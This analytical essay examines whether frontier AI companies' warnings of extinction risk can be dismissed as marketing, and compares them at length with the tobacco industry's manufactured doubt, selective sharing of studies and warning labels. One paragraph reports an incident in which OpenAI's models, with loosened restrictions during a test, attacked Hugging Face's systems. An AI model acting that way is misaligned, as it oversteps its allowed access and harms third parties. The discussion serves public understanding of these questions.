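# Can a company's warnings about its own product be dismissed as marketing?

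## What the argument says and who makes it

When a company says its own product is dangerous, critics often reply with the marketing argument, the claim that an industry issues such warnings to promote its product and that listeners can therefore dismiss them. Today, critics mainly direct it at frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general AI models.

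A typical exchange began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He accused Anthropic and his former employer OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outstrips human ability. He wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade is out. Anticipating the objection, he added, "This is not a marketing stunt." A month later Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, answered in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the risk may be real and the warning may still be advertising for companies that hope to list on the stock market at trillion-dollar valuations.

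Coxon had just quit, so his warning alone might not count as a company's. But Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems to the goals their makers intend, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly agreed with Coxon's own estimate of about 10 percent, according to Mark O'Connell's *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026). All three were talking about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.

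### The argument in premises

Critics usually make the argument in a sentence or two, inside a column about something larger. Written out in full it runs roughly like this:

1. Frontier AI companies say in public that their technology could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction.
2. These companies gain money or influence when other people believe them.
3. If a company gains when people believe something about its product, then its statements to that effect are promotion.
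4. Promotion gives listeners no reason to believe what it asserts.
5. Therefore listeners can dismiss the companies' warnings.

Nobody disputes that the companies issue the warnings. To claim that they gain from the warnings is to claim that they have a conflict of interest, meaning that they gain or lose depending on what others believe. Anthropic's conflict is large. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* noted that Coxon's posts came out while the company was planning to sell shares at a projected valuation of $2 trillion.

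*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects other writers' explanations of how talk of existential risk might benefit AI companies. Such talk could make the technology look powerful, attract recruits who want to do important work, and draw in investors. It may also help with regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape rules to their own advantage. For example, a company that frightens lawmakers into requiring expensive safety procedures burdens small competitors that cannot afford them. The paper doesn't measure any of these effects, so it doesn't show how much any company has gained.

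The word "promotion" can describe a statement's purpose or only its effect. A hospital that publishes its surgical results may attract patients without having published them for that reason. "Dismiss" is also ambiguous. A juror who dismisses a witness's testimony may think the witness is lying, or may only decide to reach a verdict without it. A critic who leaves both words vague can go from the modest observation that frightening talk helps sales to the conclusion that there is nothing to fear, without defending any of the steps between.

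### Four different claims

People use "the marketing argument" to mean at least four claims: the danger is not real because the seller gains from warning about it; the seller's warnings are not evidence of danger; the warnings benefit the seller whether or not they are true; and sellers do not act as if they believe their own warnings. Each claim needs different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

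#### The danger is not real

The reasoning here is the weakest of the four. People who sell fire extinguishers gain from the fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. Showing that a danger is absent takes evidence about the danger itself, such as tests that look for it and fail to find it, or a good account of why the product could not do what people fear. The seller's gain could be evidence against the danger only if sellers in the same position had a long record of announcing dangers that never arrived. If people with nothing to sell found evidence of the harm, that would count heavily against the claim that the danger is absent.

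Richard Seymour comes closest to making this argument, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He calls the extinction scenario a fantasy because, he argues, a large language model is a fixed function with no more goals of its own than a thermostat has. Researchers may speak of its "goals" as shorthand for regularities in its output, but he says the extinction story depends on quietly treating that shorthand as a real inner cause that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation. Whether he is right about this doesn't depend on who tells the story or on Anthropic's share sale. He uses the commercial motive only to explain why the story spreads, and he says outright that he does not doubt the good faith of Coxon and Hubinger.

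It is less clear that a system needs goals in Seymour's sense to do serious harm. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of his essay, discusses an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. He argues that the models had not rebelled. In his account, engineers had given them tools and loosened their restrictions to see what they could do, and the models did what they had been set up to do. Even if he is right, Hugging Face was still attacked, and someone can warn about such systems without taking a view on whether they want things.

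#### The seller's word carries no weight

Paris Marx, a Canadian critic of the technology industry, takes a more careful line in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026). Marx advises caution about the warnings and declines to treat AI companies as "the most trustworthy narrators" of where the technology is going. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the BBC that the warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" ("Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them", April 2026). Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reprints the remark. The important word is "unsubstantiated", because it refers to the evidence the companies have failed to give, and a claim can lack evidence whatever the speaker's motive.

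Someone who dismisses the companies' warnings as marketing treats them as no evidence either way about whether AI is safe, and has to look for evidence elsewhere. To establish this view, a critic would need to show that the companies would issue much the same warnings whether or not the danger existed. A history of false alarms would support the view. Warnings that later proved accurate would count against it, as would warnings that made the company lose something it wanted to keep. The view also applies only to bare assertions. When a company publishes test results that outsiders can repeat, readers can judge the results regardless of how the company presents them.

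Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, gives a reason to discount the warnings that doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. He complains that journalists assume the people who make the technology must know best what it will do. He suspects that the industry has promoted the myth of its special genius so successfully that it has come to believe it. If he is right, the speakers are sincere but mistaken, and critics who try to prove they are lying are looking for the wrong fault.

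#### The warnings benefit the seller, true or not

Serazio says explicitly that the talk of doom is part of the sales effort, "intentional or not." A Brazilian communications strategist writes in Exame's *Seria o AIpocalipse uma grande campanha de marketing?* (2026) that the commercial effect remains even when the risk is real and the worry honest. Bender and Seymour argue that the debate about extinction also benefits AI companies by drawing public attention away from harms they already cause. Bender names environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers among these harms.

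One could in principle test the claim that warnings benefit a company by checking whether investment, sales and job applications rise after a warning, and whether regulators turn their attention away from present harms. Lost customers or laws that effectively restrict the company would be evidence against it. Noah Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, thinks the supposed benefit is close to absurd. He imagines a door-to-door salesman offering a microwave oven that cooks perfectly, leaves its owner permanently unable to work and carries a 2 to 25 percent chance of destroying the human race. Smith says he would show the man out and call the FBI. Serazio himself describes AI as deeply unpopular, which seems at odds with the idea that its makers have found a winning message, although a message can repel the public and still attract investors.

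In one case the warning really was an advertisement. In July 2026 Anthropic released a commercial that implied AI could kill everyone, as Frank Landymore (2026) reported in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. Playtech's *Creatorul Claude sugerează într-o reclamă că AI-ul ar putea ucide omenirea* describes a burning house, cameras that scan the faces in a crowd, and a voice asking who will hit the brakes, followed at once by a cemetery full of headstones. The commercial ended with a hopeful slogan about hard questions, and it ran during a World Cup match. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had at first taken it for a parody. So a company will pay to show customers the danger. But the commercial seems to be selling Anthropic's reputation as the careful developer, and we can't tell from its existence whether it brought in any business.

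This claim requires the fewest assumptions of the four, since it is compatible with every view about how dangerous AI is. It lends some support to the view that the seller's word carries no weight, because a company that profits from a warning has a reason to issue it even when it is false. But a company can have a reason to issue a false warning without issuing one.

#### The sellers do not act as if they believed it

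Brian Merchant made this charge in *Afraid of AI?* (Los Angeles Times, 2023). He wrote that someone who truly feared an immensely powerful tool would not attach it to a search engine that billions of people can use. Smith similarly asks why anyone would build a machine that they gave a 25 percent chance of ending the species, a figure he attributes to Amodei. Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treats the professed belief as sincere and is appalled by it.

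People who accept the danger also raise this point. Nate Soares, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, thinks everyone will most likely die if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, and he also asks why worried companies do not stop. Their usual answer, which Seymour sums up as "The risk is the justification," is that reckless developers will get there first if conscientious ones stand aside.

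That answer weakens the charge, because a person would go on building whether or not they believed it. Better evidence would come from choices that a sincere company and an insincere one would make differently. Suppose a government proposed a rule that bound every competitor. A company that builds only because its rivals would build anyway has no obvious reason to fight such a rule in general, though it might object to the details, so heavy lobbying against it would suggest that the company is less afraid than it claims. A company that held back a profitable product for months, at real expense, would seem more sincere. Even insincerity would settle less than critics hope, because a warning can be true whatever the speaker's motives or conduct, as it is when a smoker tells his children that cigarettes kill.

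### Where the argument comes from

The term "criti-hype" is older than the present dispute. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined it in his 2021 essay "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype" by accepting and amplifying inflated claims about a technology's power. Vinsel was complaining about academic researchers who had no product to sell and had credulously recast the boosters' promises as a list of risks, as Doug Belshaw shows by quoting him in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*.

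The journalist Joseph Bernstein made a similar argument about Facebook, which Nirit Weiss-Blatt recalls in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*. He argued that outsiders' alarm over online disinformation helped the company, because advertisers would love a machine that could persuade anybody of anything.

Merchant's column, published on 31 March 2023 in the week of an open letter that called for a pause in AI development, applied the argument to the sellers themselves. He accused them of deliberately frightening people about their own product. He saw two benefits for OpenAI: curious users would try the scary service, and corporate managers would buy it for fear that their competitors already had. Vinsel's term, "criti-hype", has since been extended to sellers' warnings. Vinsel discussed AI doom as a podcast guest on Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, and Seymour's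 essay applies the word directly to warnings from Anthropic's staff. An academic who repeats a company's boasts in a worried voice probably has no inside knowledge, but Hubinger may have some, and the term as Vinsel first used it doesn't cover how to treat warnings from someone who does.

Weiss-Blatt went further, also in 2023, and applied the charge to campaigners who sell no AI. She wrote that Altman at least has products to market, whereas for the worst offenders the panic is itself the product and the source of income. But almost everyone who speaks often about AI has a salary, a book or a reputation that depends on it, so dismissing everyone with a stake would leave very few people to listen to. The people who mock the warnings have stakes too. Weiss-Blatt herself quotes Yann LeCun, who likened AI doom to an apocalyptic religion while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, and other industry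 figures have used the marketing argument against regulation.

### Why tobacco is the comparison

Tobacco companies are the standard example of companies speaking about the harm their products do. For decades they denied that smoking caused disease, and they spent heavily on manufactured doubt, which is uncertainty deliberately created or exaggerated to delay action against a harm. Anyone who knew only the companies' financial interests could have predicted the denial, because a customer who believes that cigarettes cause cancer has a reason to quit, and a legislator who believes it has a reason to act.

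Many people sensibly learned from the tobacco companies not to trust a company about the harm its own product does. With cigarettes, that distrust meant worrying more than the companies wanted. People who make the marketing argument apply the same distrust to AI companies that warn of harm, and conclude that we should worry less. The simple account of the tobacco companies, that firms hide what would reduce their sales, cannot explain these warnings, because it predicts that AI companies would keep quiet.

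A critic who still distrusts the warnings therefore has to explain why admitting danger would help AI companies commercially when it would have ruined tobacco companies. Merchant's explanation is that AI companies sell "fearsome power", so frightening customers does the companies no damage. The Exame column contrasts them with a carmaker, which would only arouse suspicion by admitting that its car might decide for itself where to take the driver. This explanation has some merit, because the capability that people fear in an AI system is very close to the capability they pay for, whereas cancer was never a reason to buy cigarettes. But another explanation is that the people giving the warnings believe them and have reasons to, so a critic has to do more than show that the commercial explanation is possible.

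## How tobacco companies manufactured doubt

Medical researchers had evidence against cigarettes well before the tobacco companies organised a reply. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, published a paper in 1939 linking smoking with lung cancer, and that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* carried a confirming study in 1950. Most smokers did not read medical journals, but in December 1952 Reader's Digest, which then had the largest circulation of any publication in the world, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The following year doctors at a New York cancer hospital showed that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours, and national newspapers covered the story. The philosophers Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) write in *How to Beat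 Science and Influence People* that the "tobacco industry panicked". Their account of these years mostly follows *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway.

### The Plaza Hotel and the Frank Statement

On 14 December 1953 the heads of most of the large American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The next day they met John Hill, and they hired his public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. Hill thought ordinary advertising would fail because readers would see the companies' self-interest in it. He proposed an industry body that would appear to sponsor research into smoking. In practice it would promote scientists who doubted the link with cancer and pay for research on other causes of the disease. The companies would also keep calling for more research, which implied that the existing research was not good enough.

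The companies also agreed not to compete with one another on safety. *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), a D.C. Circuit appeal ruling in the federal government's later case against the industry, quotes the public relations firm's planning memorandum. No company was to claim that filters, toasting or anything else made its brand "less likely to cause you-know-what." A company that advertised a safer cigarette would have been telling smokers that other brands were dangerous, so the agreement removed one way competition might have exposed the danger.

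On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. The advertisement reached an estimated 43 million people. It took what the judges call the "open question" position, that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer, that cigarettes did not injure health, and that scientists needed to do more research. The industry kept to this position for more than forty years. A surviving draft shows how carefully the companies chose their words. According to Trinity College, the text had described the researchers who found a link with cancer as people of "unquestioned professional standing", and someone took out "unquestioned". The sceptics became "eminent doctors and researchers", and because there were so few of them, the editors wrote "many" instead of giving a number.

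The Frank Statement also announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which Hill had suggested. The companies hired a well-known geneticist, C. C. Little, to run it. In 1954 the committee sent a booklet, *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy*, to 176,800 doctors and another 15,000 copies to editors, reporters, columnists and members of Congress, according to a passage from Oreskes and Conway in *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*. A poll two years later found little sign of alarm among the press or the public.

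Some of the research the committee paid for was good. The committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer, and Weatherall and colleagues find no flaw in his methods. The tobacco companies valued his work because evidence of other causes of lung cancer made it easier to argue that cigarettes might not be to blame.

### Lawyers and the choice of research

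The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research, and in 1958 the companies added the Tobacco Institute, which handled lobbying and publicity. Through these bodies they funded "special projects", which the D.C. Circuit describes as research meant to supply favourable results for the industry's public statements and witnesses for its lawsuits. Lawyers had a large part in this. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the trial ruling under review in that appeal, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) covered the lawyers' involvement in the special projects and the "special accounts" they kept in separate parts of her opinion. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) had already examined the lawyers' role in selecting projects, using memoranda they had sent one another.

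Lawyers don't usually help choose experiments. A scientist who wants to know whether smoke causes tumours will pick the experiment most likely to find out. That experiment is risky for a company facing lawsuits, because a sick smoker's lawyer could show the result to a jury. When the companies later worked on secondhand smoke, they again feared that their own studies might come out badly, according to internal documents the government produced at trial. They set up a separate Center for Indoor Air Research so that the work would look independent. The government also presented evidence that employees and attorneys had destroyed documents and suppressed research.

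### What the companies knew and what they said

Historians can compare the tobacco companies' public campaign with their private opinions because many internal papers became public in the 1990s. Some came from Merrell Williams, who took them while working for a law firm that served the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, as Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* recounts. Others came through Congress and from the private papers of a former British American Tobacco officer, according to *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995). Lawsuits then forced the release of many more.

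By November 1961 the companies had been telling the public for nearly eight years that cigarettes were not harmful. On 15 November, Wakeham, a research manager at Philip Morris, told the company's research and development committee that his laboratory had confirmed that cigarette smoke contained at least trace amounts of 42 compounds identified as carcinogens. Richard Kluger, who quotes the memorandum, adds that Wakeham thought the company could and should change its product in response. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, summarised for his company a report on smoking that the US Surgeon General had not yet released.

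The record from these early years partly supports the companies' defenders. Kessler herself found that scientists had not reached a consensus between 1953 and 1964, although the evidence kept growing. In 1957 Surgeon General Leroy Burney called excessive smoking "one of the causative factors of lung cancer" (reprinted in *Employing the Precautionary Principle to Evaluate the Use of E-Cigarettes*), but he was ahead of many doctors. So a company that said in 1954 that the link with lung cancer was unproven was not obviously lying. It is harder to excuse companies for claiming that cigarettes did no harm, or for insisting after 1964 that the question was still open. Kessler found that the companies began their joint campaign of denial in the 1950s even though they acknowledged the link in their own documents.

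The best-known of the papers is a 1969 Brown & Williamson proposal. "Doubt is our product," its author wrote, because doubt was the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* makes an educated guess that the author was Robert Pittman, a brand marketing supervisor. The proposal was for cigarette advertisements with a defensive text about smoking and disease printed alongside the picture. The company developed some for its Kool brand and tested them on focus groups. The phrase is close to a definition of manufactured doubt. It isn't quite a confession that the company knew cigarettes killed, though people often quote it as one. A list of objectives filed next to the proposal calls the belief that smoking causes lung cancer a "false conviction" based on rumour and fanaticism. Whoever wrote the list may have believed this.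 The proposal shows that the company set out to create a controversy, and the evidence that people in the industry knew otherwise comes from papers like Wakeham's.

Fred Panzer, a public relations man at the Tobacco Institute, described the campaign in a memorandum of 1 May 1972, which SourceWatch quotes. He wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry had followed a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". The courts found that the industry had also made many outright denials.

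The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a racketeering law. The trial lasted nine months and included almost 14,000 exhibits. On 17 August 2006, Judge Kessler ruled that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers. She found that they had falsely denied that smoking causes disease, that nicotine is addictive, that they adjusted nicotine levels to keep people smoking, and that secondhand smoke harms others. According to the D.C. Circuit's summary of the evidence, the companies knew by the early 1970s that smokers of low-tar brands compensate by puffing harder or more often, but kept marketing these brands to reassure smokers. PBS's *Judge Finds Big Tobacco Guilty of Racketeering Conspiracy* quotes Kessler as writing that the companies had "lied, misrepresented and deceived" the public for more than 50 years.

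The government failed to prove that the companies had deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. The companies maintained that their pledges in the Frank Statement had been true when they made them, and Philip Morris told reporters that neither the law nor the evidence supported the ruling (Los Angeles Times, *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*). The appeal judges upheld most of the ruling in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010 (Tobacco Control Laws, *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*). By then the campaign's main organisations were gone, including the Tobacco Institute, which the companies had dissolved under a 1998 settlement with 46 states.

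### How true results can mislead

Much of what the companies told the public was false, but some of their most useful material was true. They collected real studies by independent scientists that happened to find little or no harm, and made sure doctors and politicians saw them. Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model to test how much this practice, which they call selective sharing, could mislead people by itself.

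In the model, scientists choose between two actions, A and B. They know that A succeeds half the time, but not whether B is slightly better or slightly worse. In the simulations, B is always better. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, the scientists who favour B try it a fixed number of times, while those who favour A use A and produce no evidence about B. They all share their results with their neighbours in a network, then revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for adjusting a probability to new evidence. A run stops when either all the scientists have settled on A or all are at least 99 percent sure that B is better.

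A second group, the policy makers, do no experiments. They start out sceptical of B, and they listen to some of the scientists and to a propagandist who wants them to prefer A. The propagandist sees every result but passes on only those that happen to favour A. He doesn't fabricate results or interfere with the scientists. Under many settings, the scientists arrived at the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. Without the propagandist, the policy makers usually got it right.

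Suppose that exposure to a substance raises the chance of an illness from 50 percent to 60 percent. In a study of ten exposed people, the most likely result is six ill, but chance has a large effect in such a small group. About 37 percent of honest studies will find five or fewer ill, and someone who reads only one of these will see no sign of harm. If twenty teams each run such a study, about seven will get a reassuring result.

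Suppose a legislator starts out thinking the substance is equally likely to be harmless or to have this effect. The twenty studies together would typically report 120 people ill out of 200, and by Bayes' rule her confidence in the harm would rise from 50 percent to about 98 percent. But a lobbyist sends her only the seven reassuring studies. Typically, four of these found five people ill, two found four and one found three, for a total of 31 out of 70. If she takes these for a fair sample, her confidence in the harm drops below 5 percent, even though every number she read is correct.

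Hearing from scientists directly helps her, though perhaps not enough. Ten typical studies, each with 60 people ill out of 100, would raise her confidence to about 88 percent, but adding the lobbyist's seven would lower it to about 26 percent. She may be counting some studies twice, once from the scientist and once from the lobbyist. The policy makers in the model can do this too, which Weatherall and colleagues defend by arguing that repetition does make evidence more persuasive. When they removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker, but the results followed the same pattern.

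Larger studies give the lobbyist fewer misleading results to use. With 100 exposed people in each study, only about 3 percent of studies find 50 or fewer ill. If the scientists had put the same 200 people into two studies of 100, there would have been only about a 5 percent chance that the lobbyist had anything to send. Policy makers in the simulations also did better when the studies were larger, when the true effect was stronger, and when they consulted more of the scientists. But they often did worse when more scientists joined the field and each policy maker still listened to the same small number, because the propagandist then had more stray results to choose from.

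A long scientific debate could also do damage. If the propagandist influences policy makers more than the scientists do, each further round of debate moves the policy makers further from the truth. An industry in that position benefits from calling for more research, because this delays regulation and the research produces new results it can select from.

The propagandist can also pay for his own experiments and publish only the ones he likes. This works best if he makes each experiment as small as possible. With enough money for 1,000 trials of B, he could run each trial as a separate study and report only the failures, making it seem that B never works. But Weatherall and colleagues found that in many cases this was less effective than sharing other people's results, especially when many scientists were working on a hard problem. Funding experiments also costs more, and readers may ignore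 research once they learn who paid for it.

Journalists who try to be fair can unintentionally slow the public's progress towards the truth. In another version of the model, a journalist reports one result for each side in every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but in many settings much more slowly than when the journalist reported two results chosen at random, and balanced reporting never did better. From 1949 to 1987, the Federal Communications Commission required American broadcasters to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way. Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used this rule to insist on publicity for its own side.

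Unlike many real policy makers, those in the model never ask why the propagandist sent them these studies and not others. Weatherall and colleagues mention that people might adjust for this, but leave it to later research to study how well that would work. A simulation also cannot show that selective sharing delayed action on smoking. Doctors and legislators smoked too, and the companies gave generously to politicians, so change might have come slowly anyway. Weatherall and colleagues think the model and the historical record together give strong reasons to count the campaign as an important cause of the delay. That seems fair, though much of the support comes from the historical record.

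### What the denials told the public

The legislator could have protected herself by asking what the lobbyist would have sent if the substance were harmless. About twelve of the twenty small studies would then have found five or fewer people ill, compared with seven studies if it were harmful. Either way, he could easily have found five to send her. So she could learn very little from five reassuring studies, however good each one was.

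The same goes for the Frank Statement. The companies had a commercial reason to publish it whether or not cigarettes were deadly, so a smoker who read it learned almost nothing about whether smoking caused cancer. The denial was not evidence of harm either, and someone who concluded from it alone that cigarettes were dangerous would have been right only by luck.

Researchers outside the companies settled the question. In the late 1940s, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, compared the smoking habits of lung cancer patients with those of other patients. Both teams found a link between smoking and lung cancer. *The Internationalisation of Tobacco Control, 1950–2010* notes that Doll and Hill did not know about the American study, which came out just before theirs. Having two independent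 studies mattered because outsiders can be suspected of bias too. When Wynder visited the British Ministry of Health in 1953, officials doubted his objectivity, but they could not so easily attribute the result to his enthusiasm when Doll and Hill had reached it without him.

The Royal College of Physicians in London reported on the risks of smoking in 1962, and the US Surgeon General's advisory committee followed on 11 January 1964. The American committee drew on more than 7,000 scientific articles and linked smoking with lung cancer, chronic bronchitis, emphysema and heart disease. Kessler treated its report as marking a scientific consensus. Reviewing the whole literature is one of the best defences against selective sharing, because a committee that reads everything will find the reassuring studies but also see how many others found harm.

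The companies went on calling the question open for another three decades. Later, when sick smokers sued, the companies argued that everyone had always known smoking was bad for you, so a person who started in 1962 and later got lung cancer had only himself to blame. Robert Proctor, a historian at Stanford, described this argument in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007). It was a strange argument for the industry to make, because it had spent most of those years paying to persuade smokers otherwise.

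## When tobacco companies warned about cigarettes

From January 1966, every pack of cigarettes sold in the United States carried a health warning. The companies printed it while still saying it was an open question whether smoking was harmful, and they eventually used it as a defense when sick smokers sued them. They also paid for advertisements telling teenagers not to smoke. In the late 1990s some of them began to admit outright that smoking was dangerous, and the admission didn't always ruin them.

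When a legislature or court requires a warning, the public learns what the legislators or judges concluded, but nothing about what the company believes.

### The labels on the packs

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, acted soon after the Surgeon General's committee reported in January 1964. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* (1992) recounts that the commission wrote a rule requiring every pack and advertisement to disclose that smoking is dangerous and "may cause death from cancer and other diseases." The rule was due to take effect on 1 January 1965, but Congress asked the commission to wait and passed its own law in July 1965. That law required packs to read "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." It also prohibited state and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on packs and, until July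 1969, any health statement in advertisements.

The warning no longer mentioned cancer or death. *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention* attributes the milder wording to political pressure from the industry, which also lobbied to stop states and cities from writing their own warnings. The historian Sarah Milov told Jordan Friedman of History.com that the companies preferred dealing with Congress because it was friendlier to them than the agencies were.

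The label seems to have hurt the companies very little. In 1967 the commission reported to Congress that the warning had not affected consumption, and that sales had risen in the first two months after it appeared, according to *The effectiveness of anti-vaping health communication campaigns*. Two months of sales prove little, since nobody knows what smokers would have bought without the label. But the people the commission surveyed complained that the wording was too vague, and the commission recommended naming specific diseases such as cancer.

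By 1969 the companies faced threats more serious than a warning label. The commission had reopened its plan for warnings in advertisements, the Federal Communications Commission was considering a ban on cigarette commercials on radio and television, and the California Senate had voted to ban print and broadcast advertising. Congress then passed a second law, which banned the broadcast commercials and strengthened the label to "Warning: The Surgeon General Has Determined That Cigarette Smoking Is Dangerous to Your Health." But it also protected the companies by barring states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of properly labelled cigarettes.

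Even the loss of television advertising may have appealed to tobacco companies. According to Mother Jones, Philip Morris president Joseph Cullman saw that a newcomer could hardly afford to launch a brand without it. He struck a bargain with Congress, and references to cancer and other diseases were removed from the proposed label.

Both labels were true, but they told smokers much less than the government's own advisers had concluded by 1964. Someone who read "may be hazardous" could not tell whether cigarettes carried a small risk or were likely to kill a large share of lifelong smokers. The 1969 text also helped the companies by attributing the judgement to the Surgeon General, so a company could print it on every pack and go on disputing it. *Young Adults' Perceptions of Cigarette Warning Labels* reports that in 1981 the commission concluded that the warning had become overexposed, outdated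 and abstract, and that smokers did not feel it applied to them. Congress required packs to name lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema in 1984, twenty years after the commission first tried to make them mention cancer.

### The label as a shield in court

Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942 and developed lung cancer. She and her husband sued three cigarette companies in 1983, and she died the next year. At trial the jury found that one of the companies, Liggett, had failed to warn her adequately before 1966 and had broken promises about health in its advertising. It awarded her husband $400,000. It gave her estate nothing because it also found that she had knowingly taken the risk and bore 80 percent of the responsibility for her injuries.

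The jury never considered much of what the companies had told the public after 1965. The lower courts had ruled that once Congress had prescribed a label, a smoker could not win damages by arguing that the company should have warned her more fully. The Supreme Court decided in 1992 that this went too far. Seven justices agreed that the 1965 law did not block damages suits. The nine justices split three ways over the 1969 law. Three thought it blocked none of the family's claims, and two thought it blocked all of them. The other four, whose view decided the case, considered each claim separately.

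Under their ruling, a smoker could not sue by claiming that a company's advertising or promotion after 1969 should have carried more or clearer warnings, or that cheerful advertisements had cancelled out the official label. But she could still sue a company for breaking an express promise about its product, for lying, or for conspiring with other companies to hide the facts. She could also bring claims based only on how a company had tested or researched its cigarettes.

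Mother Jones goes too far in writing that the 1969 law essentially stopped states from awarding any damages. The law blocked the most natural claim, that the company should have told the smoker more, but left harder ones, where a smoker usually needs documents to prove what the company knew. Smokers kept bringing these harder claims. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008), the company again argued that federal law protected it, this time from smokers who said the word "light" had deceived them. The Court let their suit go ahead. Congress could have avoided the problem by expressly preserving people's right to sue, as it did in 1986 when it required warnings on smokeless tobacco and stopped states from adding their own.

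*Assumption of Risk and the Role of Health Warnings Labels* (2020), which draws on secret company records from 1964, argues that the industry manipulated the label's wording to protect itself in litigation. But the justices noted that the companies had been fighting smokers' lawsuits since the 1950s and apparently never claimed before *Cipollone* that the labelling law blocked such suits. A lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument that the 1965 law had given the industry "the preemption it asked for", which did not include protection from these suits. The two accounts are compatible, because a company lawyer in 1964 could have valued a label as proof that a smoker knew the risk, which is roughly how the *Cipollone* jury reasoned, without expecting the law to prevent her from suing.

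### "Everyone knew"

Tobacco companies relied on more than the warning labels to argue that smokers had always known the risk. In *Should Historians Be Working for the Tobacco Industry?*, an essay reprinted by History News Network, Robert Proctor calls "common knowledge" and "open controversy" the twin pillars of the industry's defence. The companies' lawyers blamed smokers for taking a known risk, but also argued that the companies had acted properly in denying the danger because scientists still had reasonable doubts. By early 2004, at least 29 historians had testified for the industry and two for the smokers' side. Proctor told a public health conference that part of the job of the industry's historians was to find old warnings against tobacco in film, radio, television and popular writing.

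A Norwegian government report notes that the two positions are in tension. They don't strictly contradict each other, because people can believe something before scientists have proved it. The report also says that most courts would not let the companies defeat a suit just by blaming the smoker, though the companies could still tell the jury that the smoker deserved no compensation.

Proctor replies with opinion polls going back to the 1940s. He told Medical Xpress that millions of people in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s did not know that tobacco caused lung cancer or heart disease. He also found letters from that period in which smokers complained to the companies that the government was brainwashing them, and mentioned a grandmother who had reached 82. Proctor also has a stake in this. He discloses in *Everyone knew but no one had proof* that he has testified for people suing the industry,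 but the polls don't depend on his word.

A twelve-year-old in 1967 might have known that cigarettes were bad for him, as sweets were, without knowing that they could give him lung cancer or emphysema. The pack would not have told him, because the first warning label didn't name any disease. Yet courts outside America have also accepted versions of the argument that smokers knew the risks. South Korea's Supreme Court held that cigarettes had no defect in their warnings because news reports had made the risks widely known. *Epidemiological evidence in law* objects that long-term smokers often start as children, at an age when it isn't clear that they understand the risks.

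In this one setting, then, tobacco companies profited from the public's awareness of danger.

### Advertising to teenagers

Philip Morris aired its "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign on national television between 1998 and 2002 without a court order to do so. The advertisements generally showed young people explaining their firm decision not to smoke. *Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich, 2002) noted that they left out addiction and the long-term diseases. In February 2000, the American Legacy Foundation, created by the tobacco companies' 1998 settlement with the states, began running a rival campaign called "truth", which concentrated on those subjects and on the industry's marketing to the young. One of its advertisements, "Body Bags", told viewers that the industry's product killed 1,200 people a day.

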